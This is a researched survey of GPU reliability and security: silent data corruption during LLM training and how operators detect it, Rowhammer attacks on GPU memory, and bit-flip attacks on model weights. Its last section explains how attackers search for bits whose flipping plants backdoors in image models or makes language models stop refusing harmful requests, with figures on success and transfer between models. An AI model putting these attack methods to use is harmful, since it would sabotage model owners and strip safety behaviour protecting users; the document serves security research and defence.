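A number in GPU memory can be wrong because a bit flipped after the GPU stored it, or because a defective multiplier or adder computed it incorrectly. ECC is designed to detect bit flips, which leave the data inconsistent with its stored check bits. If the number was computed incorrectly, the memory controller calculates the check bits from the wrong number, so they match and ECC detects no error.

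Many accounts blur this difference. The reference page *Silent data corruption* defines the term as a wrong answer to an arithmetic operation, but attributes it to the failure of protections such as ECC. Memory ECC doesn't check multiplication, so a GPU with a defective multiplier can produce wrong answers without any ECC failure.

Engineers at Meta documented silent arithmetic errors in ordinary processors before most of the work on GPUs. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) traces failures in one application to a processor that miscalculated powers of certain numbers. No log entry or health warning on the machine pointed to the fault. The engineers had to cut a 430,000-line test program down to 60 lines to isolate it.

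The best evidence on GPUs comes from ByteDance. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data in the company's clusters. They attribute most of the company's silent-corruption incidents to defective GPUs and rule out ECC-protected memory as the source. The number of ECC errors on a GPU was unrelated to its silent errors. The silent errors also depended on what the GPU was calculating, and some appeared only with certain number formats or input ranges.

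Four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication made no errors in BF16 or FP16, but each made errors in FP32, FP64 (a 64-bit format) or both. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for the longer formats fail more often because they are larger and more complex. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to electrical wear, which slowly changes the resistance of the circuits.

This evidence is good for the 23 GPUs but weaker for silent corruption in general. The team confirmed a defect by rerunning the same work until the error came back. This method would almost never confirm a one-time memory flip that ECC missed, because the cell would work normally in every rerun. Zheng and colleagues also list "memory paths" among the possible sources of faults, so some errors could have occurred as data moved between memory and the arithmetic units.

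Other operators provide less detail. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on training two language models, attributes corruption to arithmetic logic and pipeline registers, the small stores that hold values between stages of a calculation. Wan and colleagues traced one ByteDance case to a computation error that depended on the number format. Meta's table lists six silent corruptions separately from 72 faults in HBM and 19 in on-chip memory, but doesn't identify their source. Google's estimate doesn't separate memory faults from arithmetic faults either.

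Nearly all the confirmed cases are arithmetic faults, and the published reports can't show how much silent corruption comes from corrupted bits in memory. ECC can miss some patterns of several flipped bits, and the errors it misses can't be counted because they aren't logged.

The two kinds of fault may also cause different errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes three million simulator-hours of faults in the logic circuits of a data-centre GPU. It covers errors that change several bits at once and how errors are grouped across a warp, a set of threads that the GPU runs together. Experiments that flip one bit of a weight reproduce neither pattern, so they may be a poor guide to what a defective arithmetic unit does.

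### Training on faulty machines

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a cloud provider lent Ma, Pei and colleagues 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent corruption, and 15 healthy ones for comparison. The paper describes the chips only as "accelerators", so its results may not come from GPUs.

The team paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, and confirmed that all the healthy machines gave exactly the same results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

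They first looked at individual calculations. After each part of a layer, they compared the two results and replaced the faulty machine's values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the forward attention calculation were wrong, while on several others only a few in a billion were. Individual values could be very wrong even on machines that rarely made errors.

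Next they looked at the gradient, the set of adjustments that one training step makes to the weights. This time they let errors build up within a step but restored the correct weights afterwards. They measured the size of the gradient error as a fraction of the correct gradient:

worst error = largest value over all steps of ‖faulty gradient − correct gradient‖ / ‖correct gradient‖

The bars denote the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The worst machine reached 5.1%, and 12 of the 15 stayed below 2%.

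Finally, they let the errors accumulate. The weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machines, but the loss curves were nearly identical. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift too. On most of the machines, the weights drifted at similar speeds, although the error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues conclude that even a small error can push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how quickly the paths separate.

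A model trained on a faulty machine can end up with different weights and still be about as accurate. The team also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one of them, CosmosQA, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and those from 14 of the faulty machines scored between 89.8% and 90.8%. Their answers differed from the healthy model's on at most 6.2% of questions, while shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of answers.

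The model from the remaining machine, Node 6, scored zero. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, with too few steps left to recover. The same model had scored 56.3% before fine-tuning, so the corruption had destroyed abilities the model already had. On some other machines the loss jumped earlier and recovered, and those models ended up normal.

Node 6 was not one of the machines with the most errors. In the earlier tests, only about two in a billion of its forward attention values were wrong, and its gradient error never exceeded 0.4%. The machine with the most errors produced a model that scored 90.6%. The size and timing of a few errors seem to matter more than the total number, so an error rate is a weak guide to the risk for a model.

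These experiments probably exaggerate the harm from modest errors, because each model trained entirely on one faulty machine. A large run averages one bad GPU's gradient with those of thousands of healthy ones, which shrinks a modest error. But a NaN or an enormous number still corrupts the average and, as Wan and colleagues point out, spreads to every machine in the run. The experiments probably also understate how many errors a large run would encounter, because they were short compared with months of training and their constant comparisons slowed the machines down, which seemed to suppress some errors.

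A case at ByteDance resembled Node 6 much more than the quiet drift. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in the first two runs, not in the next two, and then in at least four later ones, at different steps. A software bug would normally have caused the jump at the same point each time. The engineers stopped the training and took the suspect machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

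Studies that inject faults help explain why outcomes vary so much. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, corrupted calculations in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults produced NaNs or brief jumps in the loss, and others left the weights permanently different. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious removed most of the harm.

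In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of a fault depended heavily on its location when the fault occurred while the model was computing its output. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that attention uses to compare tokens, caused lasting changes in training. During the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, location mattered much less than the exponents of the gradient values. Their models had about one billion weights or fewer, so neither study tests whether much larger models react the same way.

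### How operators find faulty GPUs

Before a new machine enters service, the provider in the study by Ma and colleagues stress-tests it, has it train a small language model, and compares the results with known correct ones. It repeats the tests when a customer returns the machine. But a large training run can use the same machines for months, and some of the 15 faulty ones had passed their checks and then developed faults during training.

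Only 25% of the ByteDance defects appeared in tests before deployment. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% more within six months, and the remaining 40% about a year after deployment. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more of them over time.

Regular testing can catch some of these later failures. Meta (2025) describes Fleetscanner, which tests machines during maintenance such as firmware upgrades. It takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet, so a GPU that fails the day after its test could corrupt work for up to two months.

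Even a well-timed test may not provoke the fault. Standard tests make the GPU repeat intensive calculations, but many defects appear only with particular operations and particular numbers. Zheng and colleagues checked how many of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs each method could find:

| Method | Share of defective GPUs found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a repeated matrix-multiplication test | 20% | Runs few kinds of calculation |
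| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | Do not reproduce the training work |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for revealing inputs | 37.5% | Still misses faults tied to real training data |
| Watching the loss and the size of the gradient | 25% | Most errors never show there |
| Checking the optimizer's records against calculated limits | 50% | Misses errors that stay within the limits |

Watching the loss adds no overhead, and engineers often first learn of a problem this way, but the warning comes late. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults, only 16% showed up in the loss, after an average of 127 steps, and by then the error had already entered the weights. Bad data or a programming mistake can also make the loss jump. Of four incidents with NaN values in one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, three came from the infrastructure and one from the user's code. Engineers tend to suspect the code first,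 and Zheng and colleagues report that they often spent days or weeks looking for bugs that did not exist.

Comparing copies of the model gives a much clearer answer. Large training runs keep several replicas of the model, which should have identical weights after every update. The Laguna engineers regularly compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each replica's weights and compare them. Any mismatch means that a GPU or the software has gone wrong. However, this check misses a wrong gradient if the replicas average it into a shared update, because they all apply the same error and their hashes still match.

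Repeating the calculation closes that gap. Ma and colleagues propose a spare replica that redoes the work of a different part of the cluster at each step and compares the gradients. It would check only one part at a time, so it could still miss an intermittent fault.

ByteDance's own system, SDCHunter, repeats the work only after something looks wrong. It goes back to a recent checkpoint, splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same training data. Healthy halves produce identical numbers because ByteDance fixes the order of calculations and communication, both in this check and in normal training. The system compares hashes at points where one group of GPUs passes its results to another, removes the group whose hashes differ and lets training resume within an hour. Engineers then compare individual layers offline to find the defective GPU.

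The system had found 40 defective GPUs by the time of the paper. Its 100% score in the comparison above is partly circular, because the system had helped identify the confirmed GPUs. A fairer measure is that it found 91% of deliberately injected faults. ByteDance doesn't give the fleet size, so the 40 GPUs can't be converted into a defect rate.

Even replay can't find every fault quickly. Some defective GPUs repeated their error in every replay, but the lowest reported rate was one in 100 million. Closer monitoring can make faults even harder to reproduce. When Zheng and colleagues recorded many intermediate results on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing. SDCHunter also starts only after an anomaly, so the silent weight drift that Ma and colleagues observed would never trigger it.

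### Models already in use

No published field study appears to have measured how much accuracy deployed models lose to hardware errors. *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), a personal blog post on tianpan.co, argues that such errors look just like a model's ordinary mistakes, such as an invented detail or a faulty step of reasoning. That is plausible because single bit flips often produced fluent text in experiments, but the post offers no field data.

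The methods that work for training are harder to use on a deployed model, which has no loss curve because nobody knows the correct answers in advance. Operators could send the same request to two GPUs and compare the replies, but ordinary differences in batching also change the text, so they would first have to make the calculations exactly repeatable.

A defective arithmetic unit would affect only the requests its GPU handles, but it would keep affecting them until someone removed the GPU. Many such defects might not harm a language model. The four ByteDance GPUs that calculated correctly in BF16 and FP16 could do most of a typical model's matrix multiplication without error. But other steps often use FP32, and about 9% of the defective GPUs first showed errors in a normalisation step.

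The ECC logs allow a rough estimate of how often memory faults would damage models on GPUs without ECC. About 5% of the GPUs on Delta and Perlmutter had at least one corrected error in roughly a year, and without ECC those errors would have been silent. If each affected GPU had a single flip in a 16-bit weight, and each flip had a 0.4% to 6% chance of causing serious damage, between one GPU in 5,000 and one in 300 would run a badly damaged model at some point in the year.

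The real figure could be higher, because affected GPUs usually logged many errors, or lower, because many flips would hit unused memory or temporary data. The estimate is also based almost entirely on HBM, whereas cards that run without ECC are mostly consumer and workstation models with GDDR. None of these studies gives a separate error rate for GDDR.

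## Rowhammer: flipping bits in GPU memory on purpose

In a Rowhammer attack, a program deliberately flips bits in memory it has no permission to write to by repeatedly reading its own data in neighbouring memory. Researchers have studied the effect in the main memory of computers and phones since 2014. In 2025, Lin and colleagues became the first to produce it in the separate memory of a graphics card, with an attack they named GPUHammer.

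### How repeated reading flips a bit

The row that the program keeps opening is the aggressor row, and the neighbouring row that loses charge is the victim row. Opening the aggressor row once is harmless, but after thousands of openings the weakest cell in the victim row may flip.

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of row openings that flips a bit. *GDDRHammer*, a 2026 study of GPU memory by Hu, Brown and colleagues, lists the thresholds that earlier researchers found in other types of memory: about 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for the newer DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. The threshold has fallen as manufacturers have packed smaller capacitors closer together. Lin and colleagues measured about 12,300 for the GDDR6 memory on an RTX A6000.

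On the A6000, the attacker has about 22 milliseconds to reach the threshold before the victim row's next refresh. The program has to alternate between reading the aggressor row and another row in the same bank, because an open row stays in the row buffer and further reads don't touch its cells. Reading the other row closes the aggressor row, so the next read has to open it again. Each pair of reads takes at least 90 nanoseconds, so 12,300 pairs take about 1.1 milliseconds, a twentieth of the time available. To protect the weakest cells by refresh alone, the card would have to refresh its memory about 20 times as often, and memory can't serve data while it is refreshing.

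A cell flips by losing charge, so it can flip in only one direction. If a full capacitor represents 1, the cell flips from 1 to 0. Some parts of a chip use the opposite convention, so their cells flip from 0 to 1. Six of the first eight flips that Lin and colleagues found went from 0 to 1, which is the harmful direction for a weight's top exponent bit.

The same weak cells tend to flip each time, so an attacker can search for them in their own memory and later use them against someone else's data. A flip isn't certain on every attempt. Lin and colleagues found that the values stored around a weak cell affect how often it flips, and that the values in its own row matter more than those in the aggressor row.

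### Target Row Refresh and its limits

Memory manufacturers responded to Rowhammer with Target Row Refresh (TRR), a defence inside the memory chip. The chip tracks rows that the controller opens often. When a refresh command arrives, the chip uses some of the time to refresh the neighbours of those rows as well, before they lose enough charge for their bits to flip.

Some versions of TRR count how often a few rows are opened, and others sample recent openings at intervals. Both can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker can mix the real aggressor row with decoys, which are rows opened only to occupy the tracker. If the decoys push the aggressor row out of the tracker, the chip refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead of the real victim row. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers tried this on DDR4 modules protected by TRR, bits flipped on about 30% of the modules.

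NVIDIA's memory suppliers don't document what protection their GDDR6 chips contain, so Lin and colleagues inferred it from the A6000's behaviour. They hammered a cell they knew to be weak while varying the number of other rows involved. The cell never flipped with 16 rows or fewer, but flipped consistently with more. They concluded that the chip has a form of TRR that tracks at most 16 rows in each bank.

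Decoys use up openings that could otherwise go to the aggressor row. When Lin and colleagues synchronized the attack with refresh, they had time for about 393,000 openings in one refresh period. Each row in the attack got about 16,000 of these, only about a third more than the threshold. The attack could not flip any cell that needed more than 16,000 openings, so the small number of flips they found reflects the limits of their method as well as the memory's resistance to the attack. *GPUThor* later confirmed this by opening the aggressor row 6.6 times as often, which produced 57,247 flips in four banks of an A6000, compared with 22 for the older method.

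### Why GPUs looked harder to attack

Rowhammer attacks on ordinary processors had existed for more than a decade before anyone made one work on a graphics card's own memory. GPU memory is harder to attack because its layout is hidden, it responds slowly, it refreshes quickly, and it has defences that nobody outside the industry had described.

An attacker needs to know which addresses lie in different rows of the same bank. On an ordinary computer, privileged software can see the physical addresses, and researchers have used them to work out the layout. On NVIDIA's cards, even privileged software can't see physical addresses, so Lin and colleagues relied on timing. Reading from two rows in the same bank takes longer than reading from two different banks, because the bank has to close one row before it opens the other.

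The A6000 is large, and its memory chips sit at varying distances from the parts of the processor that request data, so a single read takes anywhere from 280 to 370 nanoseconds. That variation was enough to mask the extra delay from a shared bank. Two addresses in the same bank should be about equally far away, so the team compared only addresses with similar individual delays, which clearly separated the pairs that shared a bank from those that didn't. Mapping one bank took about four hours. The team also found 64,000 rows per bank, more than the 16,000 to 32,000 in the paper's general description of the card.

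For very large blocks of memory, the team could reuse this map each time a program started. The addresses that programs saw changed after a restart, but each position within a block still corresponded to the same physical row.

Slow memory was a more basic obstacle. A read takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, compared with about 60 on an ordinary processor. A program that waits for each read to finish before starting the next can open rows about 100,000 times in 32 milliseconds. Divided among 20 rows, that is about 5,000 openings each, less than half the A6000's threshold. The A6000 also refreshes its memory about every 22 milliseconds, compared with every 32 to 64 for ordinary DRAM, which leaves even less time.

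Lin and colleagues solved both problems with the parallel processing that GPUs are built for. A single read is slow mainly because the request has to travel across a large chip and back, and the memory is idle for most of that time. The researchers had many threads send requests at once, so that a new one was always waiting when the bank was ready. This raised the rate to about 620,000 openings per 32 milliseconds, close to the memory's limit of about 700,000.

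Parallel threads then made it harder to evade TRR. The decoys work reliably only if the attack stays in step with the refresh commands, so that the tracker is in the same state each time the chip chooses which rows to protect. Many threads tend to drift out of step. Lin and colleagues found a combination of thread count and timing that kept the attack fast and aligned with refresh, although its rate fell from about 500,000 openings per refresh period, the most that the memory allows, to the 393,000 mentioned above.

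Rows with consecutive numbers aren't always next to each other on the chip, so the team could not reliably find both neighbours of a victim row. All eight flips came from hammering on one side. Hu and colleagues later worked out more of the physical order, hammered from both sides and reported an average of 129 flips per bank.

### Eight flips on one card

Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on each of three cards: an A6000 in a workstation, an A100 in the cloud and an RTX 3080 in a laptop. They turned ECC off on all three and spent about 30 hours on each bank. The A6000 had eight bit flips, with at least one in every bank and no more than one in any memory row. The A100 and the RTX 3080 had none.

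The four banks are about 1% of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. If the rest of the card is similar, the same method would find nearly 800 flips in all. The thresholds of the eight weak cells ranged from 12,300 openings to about 16,000, which was the most the attack could deliver. This is consistent with many more cells having thresholds just above that limit.

### What one flip did to five image models

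To test whether such flips could harm a model, the team used four that changed a 0 to a 1. They tested them on five networks trained on ImageNet, all with FP16 weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. They placed each network in memory so that one of its weights lay on the weak cell, flipped the bit and measured accuracy. For each flip, they repeated this at 50 positions to hit different weights, and reported the worst result.

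| Bit that flipped | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after, at the worst of 50 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit (first weak cell) | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Top exponent bit (second weak cell) | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| A middle mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |

The exponent flips left the networks no more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time because ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

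The worst of 50 results slightly overstates what a single attempt would do. With one of the exponent flips, the loss averaged 20% of the original accuracy if the attacker kept the more damaging of two attempts, and more than 99% if the attacker kept the most damaging of eight. This fits the finding by Hong and colleagues that about half of an image model's weights contain a dangerous bit. If each attempt has an even chance of hitting such a weight, the chance that all eight miss is 1 in 256.

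More attempts would not have helped with the mantissa flips. The memory manager in the experiment could move a network only in steps of 256 bytes, which is a multiple of the two-byte size of an FP16 weight. Moving the network therefore changes which weight lies on the weak cell, but the cell always holds the same bit position. An attacker whose weak cell holds a mantissa bit has to find another cell.

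The team also tried FP32 models and found no useful flip, because none of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit. This is weak evidence that FP32 is safe. A random weak cell has a 1 in 32 chance of lining up with that bit, so eight cells would give 0.25 matches on average, and Lin and colleagues expected to find a matching cell if they searched more banks.

BF16 and FP16 store the top exponent bit in the same position within their two bytes, so the two cells that ruined the image models would also hit the most dangerous bit of a BF16 weight. Lin and colleagues did not test BF16 or a language model.

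### What an attack on another user's model requires

In the experiment, the attacker and the owner of the model were two users of one GPU, known as co-tenants. The attack works if all of these conditions hold:

1. The attacker can run programs on the GPU that holds the model.
2. The attacker's data and the model's weights lie in nearby rows of the same banks.
3. ECC is off.
4. The memory manager reuses freed memory so predictably that the attacker can steer the model onto a weak cell.
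5. The weak cell lines up with a dangerous bit and flips in the harmful direction.

A Rowhammer attacker needs only ordinary user permissions but must be able to run their own code on the GPU. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted chatbot can't run such code. A customer who rents a whole GPU can't use Rowhammer to corrupt another customer's weights, because those weights are on a different card.

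Sharing a GPU is technically easy, however. NVIDIA's software and Google's Kubernetes service both let several users take turns on one GPU, which is called time-slicing. Taking turns doesn't protect the model, because its weights stay in memory while the attacker's program runs. One scheduler gives each user 250 milliseconds by default, and each hammering attempt in the experiment lasted 128 milliseconds, so an attempt fits into one turn. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues add that another NVIDIA service lets programs from different users run on a GPU at the same time.

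This evidence shows that users who share a GPU could attack each other, but it doesn't show how often strangers share one. *GPUHammer* gives no count of the cloud services that allow it. Sharing within a company or university needs less trust between users and may be more common. In that case, the attacker would have to be a colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's account.

**Nearby rows.** This condition is usually easy to meet with time-slicing. The A6000 spreads consecutive 256-byte pieces of data over different banks, so any two large programs will have data in the same banks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature prevents this by dividing the memory so that no two users share a bank, and its confidential computing mode prevents it by giving one customer the whole GPU. Lin and colleagues accept that both would stop their attack. But Multi-Instance GPU is mainly a feature of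 data-centre cards with HBM, as they note in *GPUBreach*, so it offers little help on the workstation cards where researchers have seen flips.

All eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC would have corrected. ECC is normally off on cards with GDDR because it takes up memory and slows the card down. NVIDIA recommended turning it on after Lin and colleagues reported the attack.

Some cloud companies also leave ECC off. Lin and colleagues found two that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default, and the provider that supplied three cards for *GPUThor* did not allow customers to turn it on. These cases show that the weakness exists in commercial clouds, but not that it exists where strangers share a card. *GPUThor* ran its cloud tests inside virtual machines that the researchers controlled, and it reports no effect on other users. Turning ECC on no longer gives complete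 protection either, because the same study got past it on an A6000.

**Steering the model onto a weak cell.** A program can open only rows that contain some of its own data, so an attacker can't hammer the middle of a large model. Part of the model has to sit between rows that the attacker controls. In the experiment, the attacker took a large block of memory, found a weak cell in it and released the piece containing that cell. The RAPIDS Memory Manager, which NVIDIA endorses for machine learning, immediately gave that piece to the next program that requested memory, which was the one loading the model.

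This is the most artificial part of the experiment. NVIDIA's standard method of allocating memory waits longer before reusing released memory, and Lin and colleagues left attacks on it for later work. The attacker also has to be present when the model loads, and each attempt at a different position would require another load. A service that loads its weights once and runs for weeks offers few chances. But the attacker may need only a few attempts, and a service that starts new copies of its model when demand rises would provide more chances.

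Finding the weak cell also takes preparation. Lin and colleagues controlled 47 of the card's 48 gigabytes while they mapped it, which would be impossible with another user's model already loaded. An attacker could do this earlier, since the map and the weak cells stay the same, but would then have to get time on the same physical card again. Faster methods have made preparation less of an obstacle. On an A6000, *GPUThor* cut the search for a usable flip from about 20 hours to less than a minute, although that search was for flips in page tables, not in weights.

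Two of the eight flips were in positions that could change a dangerous bit in an FP16 weight. With so few, an attacker on another A6000 might have found none in the banks they searched. Later tests produced tens of thousands of flips, so the most vulnerable cards almost certainly have a suitable cell.

Better hammering has made useful flips much easier to find, but the attacker still has to share a card with the model. The co-tenant attack therefore doesn't work against operators who never share a card between users. These operators still need to consider other uses of Rowhammer, because *GPUBreach*, *GDDRHammer* and a third attack, GeForge, flip bits in page tables and can take over the host computer even when it has only one tenant.

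### Which cards have shown flips

Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation and its successor, Ada, and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable, so the A6000 that Lin and colleagues tested was not unusually weak. The GeForge team also flipped bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, but failed on cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

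| Card or chip | Memory | Flips seen? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes | Lin and colleagues; Hu and colleagues; *GPUThor* |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 | GDDR6 | Yes | *GPUThor* |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Yes | Tom's Hardware, on GeForge |
| RTX 3080 (laptop version) | GDDR6 | No | Lin and colleagues; *GPUThor* |
| A10 | GDDR6 | No | *GPUThor* |
| RTX Ada workstation cards, 2000 to 6000 | GDDR6 | No | *GPUThor* |
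| L4 and L40 | GDDR6 | No | *GPUThor* |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No | *GPUThor* |
| Other cards with GDDR6X | GDDR6X | No | Tom's Hardware, on GeForge |
| Cards with GDDR7 | GDDR7 | No | Tom's Hardware, on GeForge |
| A30 | HBM2 | No | *GPUThor* |
| A100 | HBM2e | No | Lin and colleagues |
| HBM2 chips on a laboratory test board | HBM2 | Yes | Earlier tests cited by Lin and colleagues |

The discussion in *GPUThor* says that the attack worked on every Ampere card with GDDR6 that the team tried, but the paper's appendix lists two such cards, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, with no bit flips.

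A "No" in the table means that a particular method flipped no bits on the cards the researchers had. A different method might still work. Lin and colleagues saw no flips in any bank of the A6000 when they hammered 16 rows or fewer, or when they used their first choice of spacing between the rows. They found flips only after they hammered more rows and changed the spacing.

They designed their method around the defences they found on the A6000. Another chip may track more rows or use a different rule to choose which ones to refresh, in which case the same decoys wouldn't work but a different set might. The *GPUThor* team suggests that some GDDR6X chips also use refresh management, a newer scheme that gives a busy bank extra time for refreshing.

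Rowhammer studies test few GPUs because the memory is soldered to the card. Researchers who study ordinary computers can buy dozens of memory modules and swap them in one machine. Lin and colleagues explain on their project's website that GPU researchers need a new card each time, which can cost thousands of dollars. They add that the memory's manufacturer, differences between individual chips and the temperature may all affect the result. Two cards of the same model may therefore behave differently.

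Testing only part of a card can also miss rare flips. The A6000 averaged two flips per bank in the first study. If flips were a tenth as common on the A100, a test of four banks would find none almost half the time. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the negative results in *GPUThor*. *GPUThor* tested a gigabyte of memory on each of these cards, and the same amount on an A6000 would have produced more than 100,000 flips. Those cards have either much stronger cells or a defence that the attack didn't overcome.

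Some flips may also go undetected. According to Lin and colleagues, the A100's memory has on-die ECC (error correction inside the memory chip). It can repair a single flipped bit before the data leaves the chip, even when the user has turned off the card's main ECC. The test would then find nothing, although Rowhammer was working. On-die ECC would not reliably hide several flips in the same piece of data, which a stronger attack might produce.

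HBM matters most for large AI models, which run mainly on data-centre cards. As of September 2026, researchers had published no attack that flipped bits in HBM on a working GPU. But the laboratory tests in the table flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 row openings, so HBM is not inherently immune. On a card, an attacker would also have to get past the GPU's address layout and the memory's own defences. *GPUThor* reports about 110,000 openings of an aggressor row per refresh period on GDDR6 cards, more than five times the number that flipped bits in the HBM2 tests. Its attack still failed on the A30, which suggests that something other than the number of openings protected the card.

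The evidence on newer data-centre cards is weaker still. Lin and colleagues said in 2025 that the H100 was not currently affected, but they based this on its on-die ECC and had not tested one. NVIDIA's security notice, however, as *GPUBreach* describes it, suggests that Rowhammer may affect Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell cards, which include the H100 and its successors.

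## Chosen flips: lost accuracy and hidden changes in behaviour

Lin and colleagues ruined image models by flipping a bit in whichever weight was stored in a weak memory cell. An attacker who studies the model first can choose which weight to change, and can do more than destroy accuracy. Published bit-flip attacks, which flip chosen bits of a model's weights to change its behaviour, have three main aims.

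An attacker may want to make the model useless, so that it guesses or writes gibberish, but the owner will probably notice and reload the model. A more selective attacker makes the model wrong only on certain inputs, often by planting a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. The model labels photographs with the pattern as the attacker wants and handles the rest normally. An attacker may also change the model's general behaviour, for example by making a language model stop refusing harmful requests, while its ordinary test scores stay about the same. These hidden changes are the greatest threat to integrity because an owner who tests only accuracy would miss them.

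A few recent attacks, including *BitHydra* (2025) and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026), aim instead to make language models more expensive to run. The Groundhog attack targets the routers in a mixture-of-experts model, the parts that assign tokens to experts, so that the model never stops writing.

### How attackers find damaging bits

A large language model has far too many bits to test one at a time. The search therefore starts with a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the behaviour the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss estimates the effect of a small change to each weight:

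change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

One calculation gives the gradient for every weight, so the attacker can rank the weights and keep only the few with the largest gradients. But the formula is accurate only for small changes, and flipping a high exponent bit makes a very large change. The attacker therefore tests each remaining candidate by flipping the bit in a private copy of the model and measuring the loss again.

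Rakin, He and Fan published this kind of search in 2019 as the Bit-Flip Attack. It is progressive, meaning it keeps the best flip in place and ranks the weights again before choosing the next. Coalson, Woo and colleagues found in *PrisonBreak* (2024) that choosing all the bits at once did not work for their attack on language models. Each flip changes the model, so two flips that help separately may not help together.

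The search is slow for large models. Coalson and colleagues estimate that finding 25 bits to flip in a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights would take about 177 days on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. They cut this to about nine days by skipping weights and bits that were unlikely to matter. The attacker can run the search in advance, on different hardware.

The attacker can use the same method for all three aims, with a different loss function for each. To ruin a model, the attacker looks for flips that increase its ordinary errors. For a backdoor, the loss is low when images with the trigger get the attacker's label. To keep a change hidden, the attacker must also reject flips that damage normal performance. When Coalson and colleagues tried a simpler search without this check or their other refinements, the models lost an average of 15.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 2.3 points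 with the full method.

### What the attacker has to know

Most of these attacks assume the attacker has the model's exact weights. That is realistic for open models, which anyone can download, but many companies fine-tune an open model and keep the new weights private.

To test how much protection this gives, Coalson and colleagues found bits that made one model answer harmful requests when flipped, then flipped the bits at the same positions in another model. The finished Tulu 3 8B went from answering 8% of harmful requests to 70% when they used positions found in an early version, from before its final alignment training. Llama 2's own chat model went from 1% to 49% with positions found in Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

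The method failed between less closely related models. Bits chosen for an older Vicuna, built on different pre-training, raised the share in the newer one only from 18.2% to 19.5%. Bits chosen for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2 raised it in the seven-billion-weight version only from 13.8% to 16.4%. Private fine-tuning is therefore weak protection against an attacker who knows which open model was fine-tuned, but knowing only the model's family helps an attacker little.

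Some attacks need less information. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack for when the architecture is public but the owner, such as a hospital, protects the weights and data. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* describes a method for choosing which sign bits to flip without test data or gradient search. The method is meant to disrupt the model, which is easier than changing its behaviour unnoticed.

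An attacker may also be able to steal the weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used their access to GPU memory to copy weights from a language model that was serving requests.

### Backdoors in ordinary computer memory

The 2019 Bit-Flip Attack assumed an attacker could flip any bit its search selected. DeepHammer (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used Rowhammer to flip bits of models in a computer's main memory. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reported the first backdoor planted in an image classifier by Rowhammer on real hardware.

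Researchers later tried to reduce the number of flips. Two early backdoor methods needed 84 and 12 flips in ResNet-20, a small image model, and did not account for whether the memory could produce them. OneFlip, presented in 2025, needs only one flip in an FP32 model.

But real hammering rarely flips only the chosen bit, because nearby weak cells may flip too. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these collateral flips matter, using three DDR4 memory modules in a desktop computer and two image models, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. The trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel patch in the corner of the picture. The table shows the results of OneFlip on VGG-16, which was 93.3% accurate before the attack.

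| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | Accuracy on normal photographs | Triggered photographs given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

A backdoor that lowers accuracy by 18 to 41 points is easy to notice. OneFlip did better on ResNet-20, at least on the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest collateral flips. Roy and colleagues were comparing OneFlip with their own method and used the same hammering settings throughout, so gentler hammering might have given OneFlip better results.

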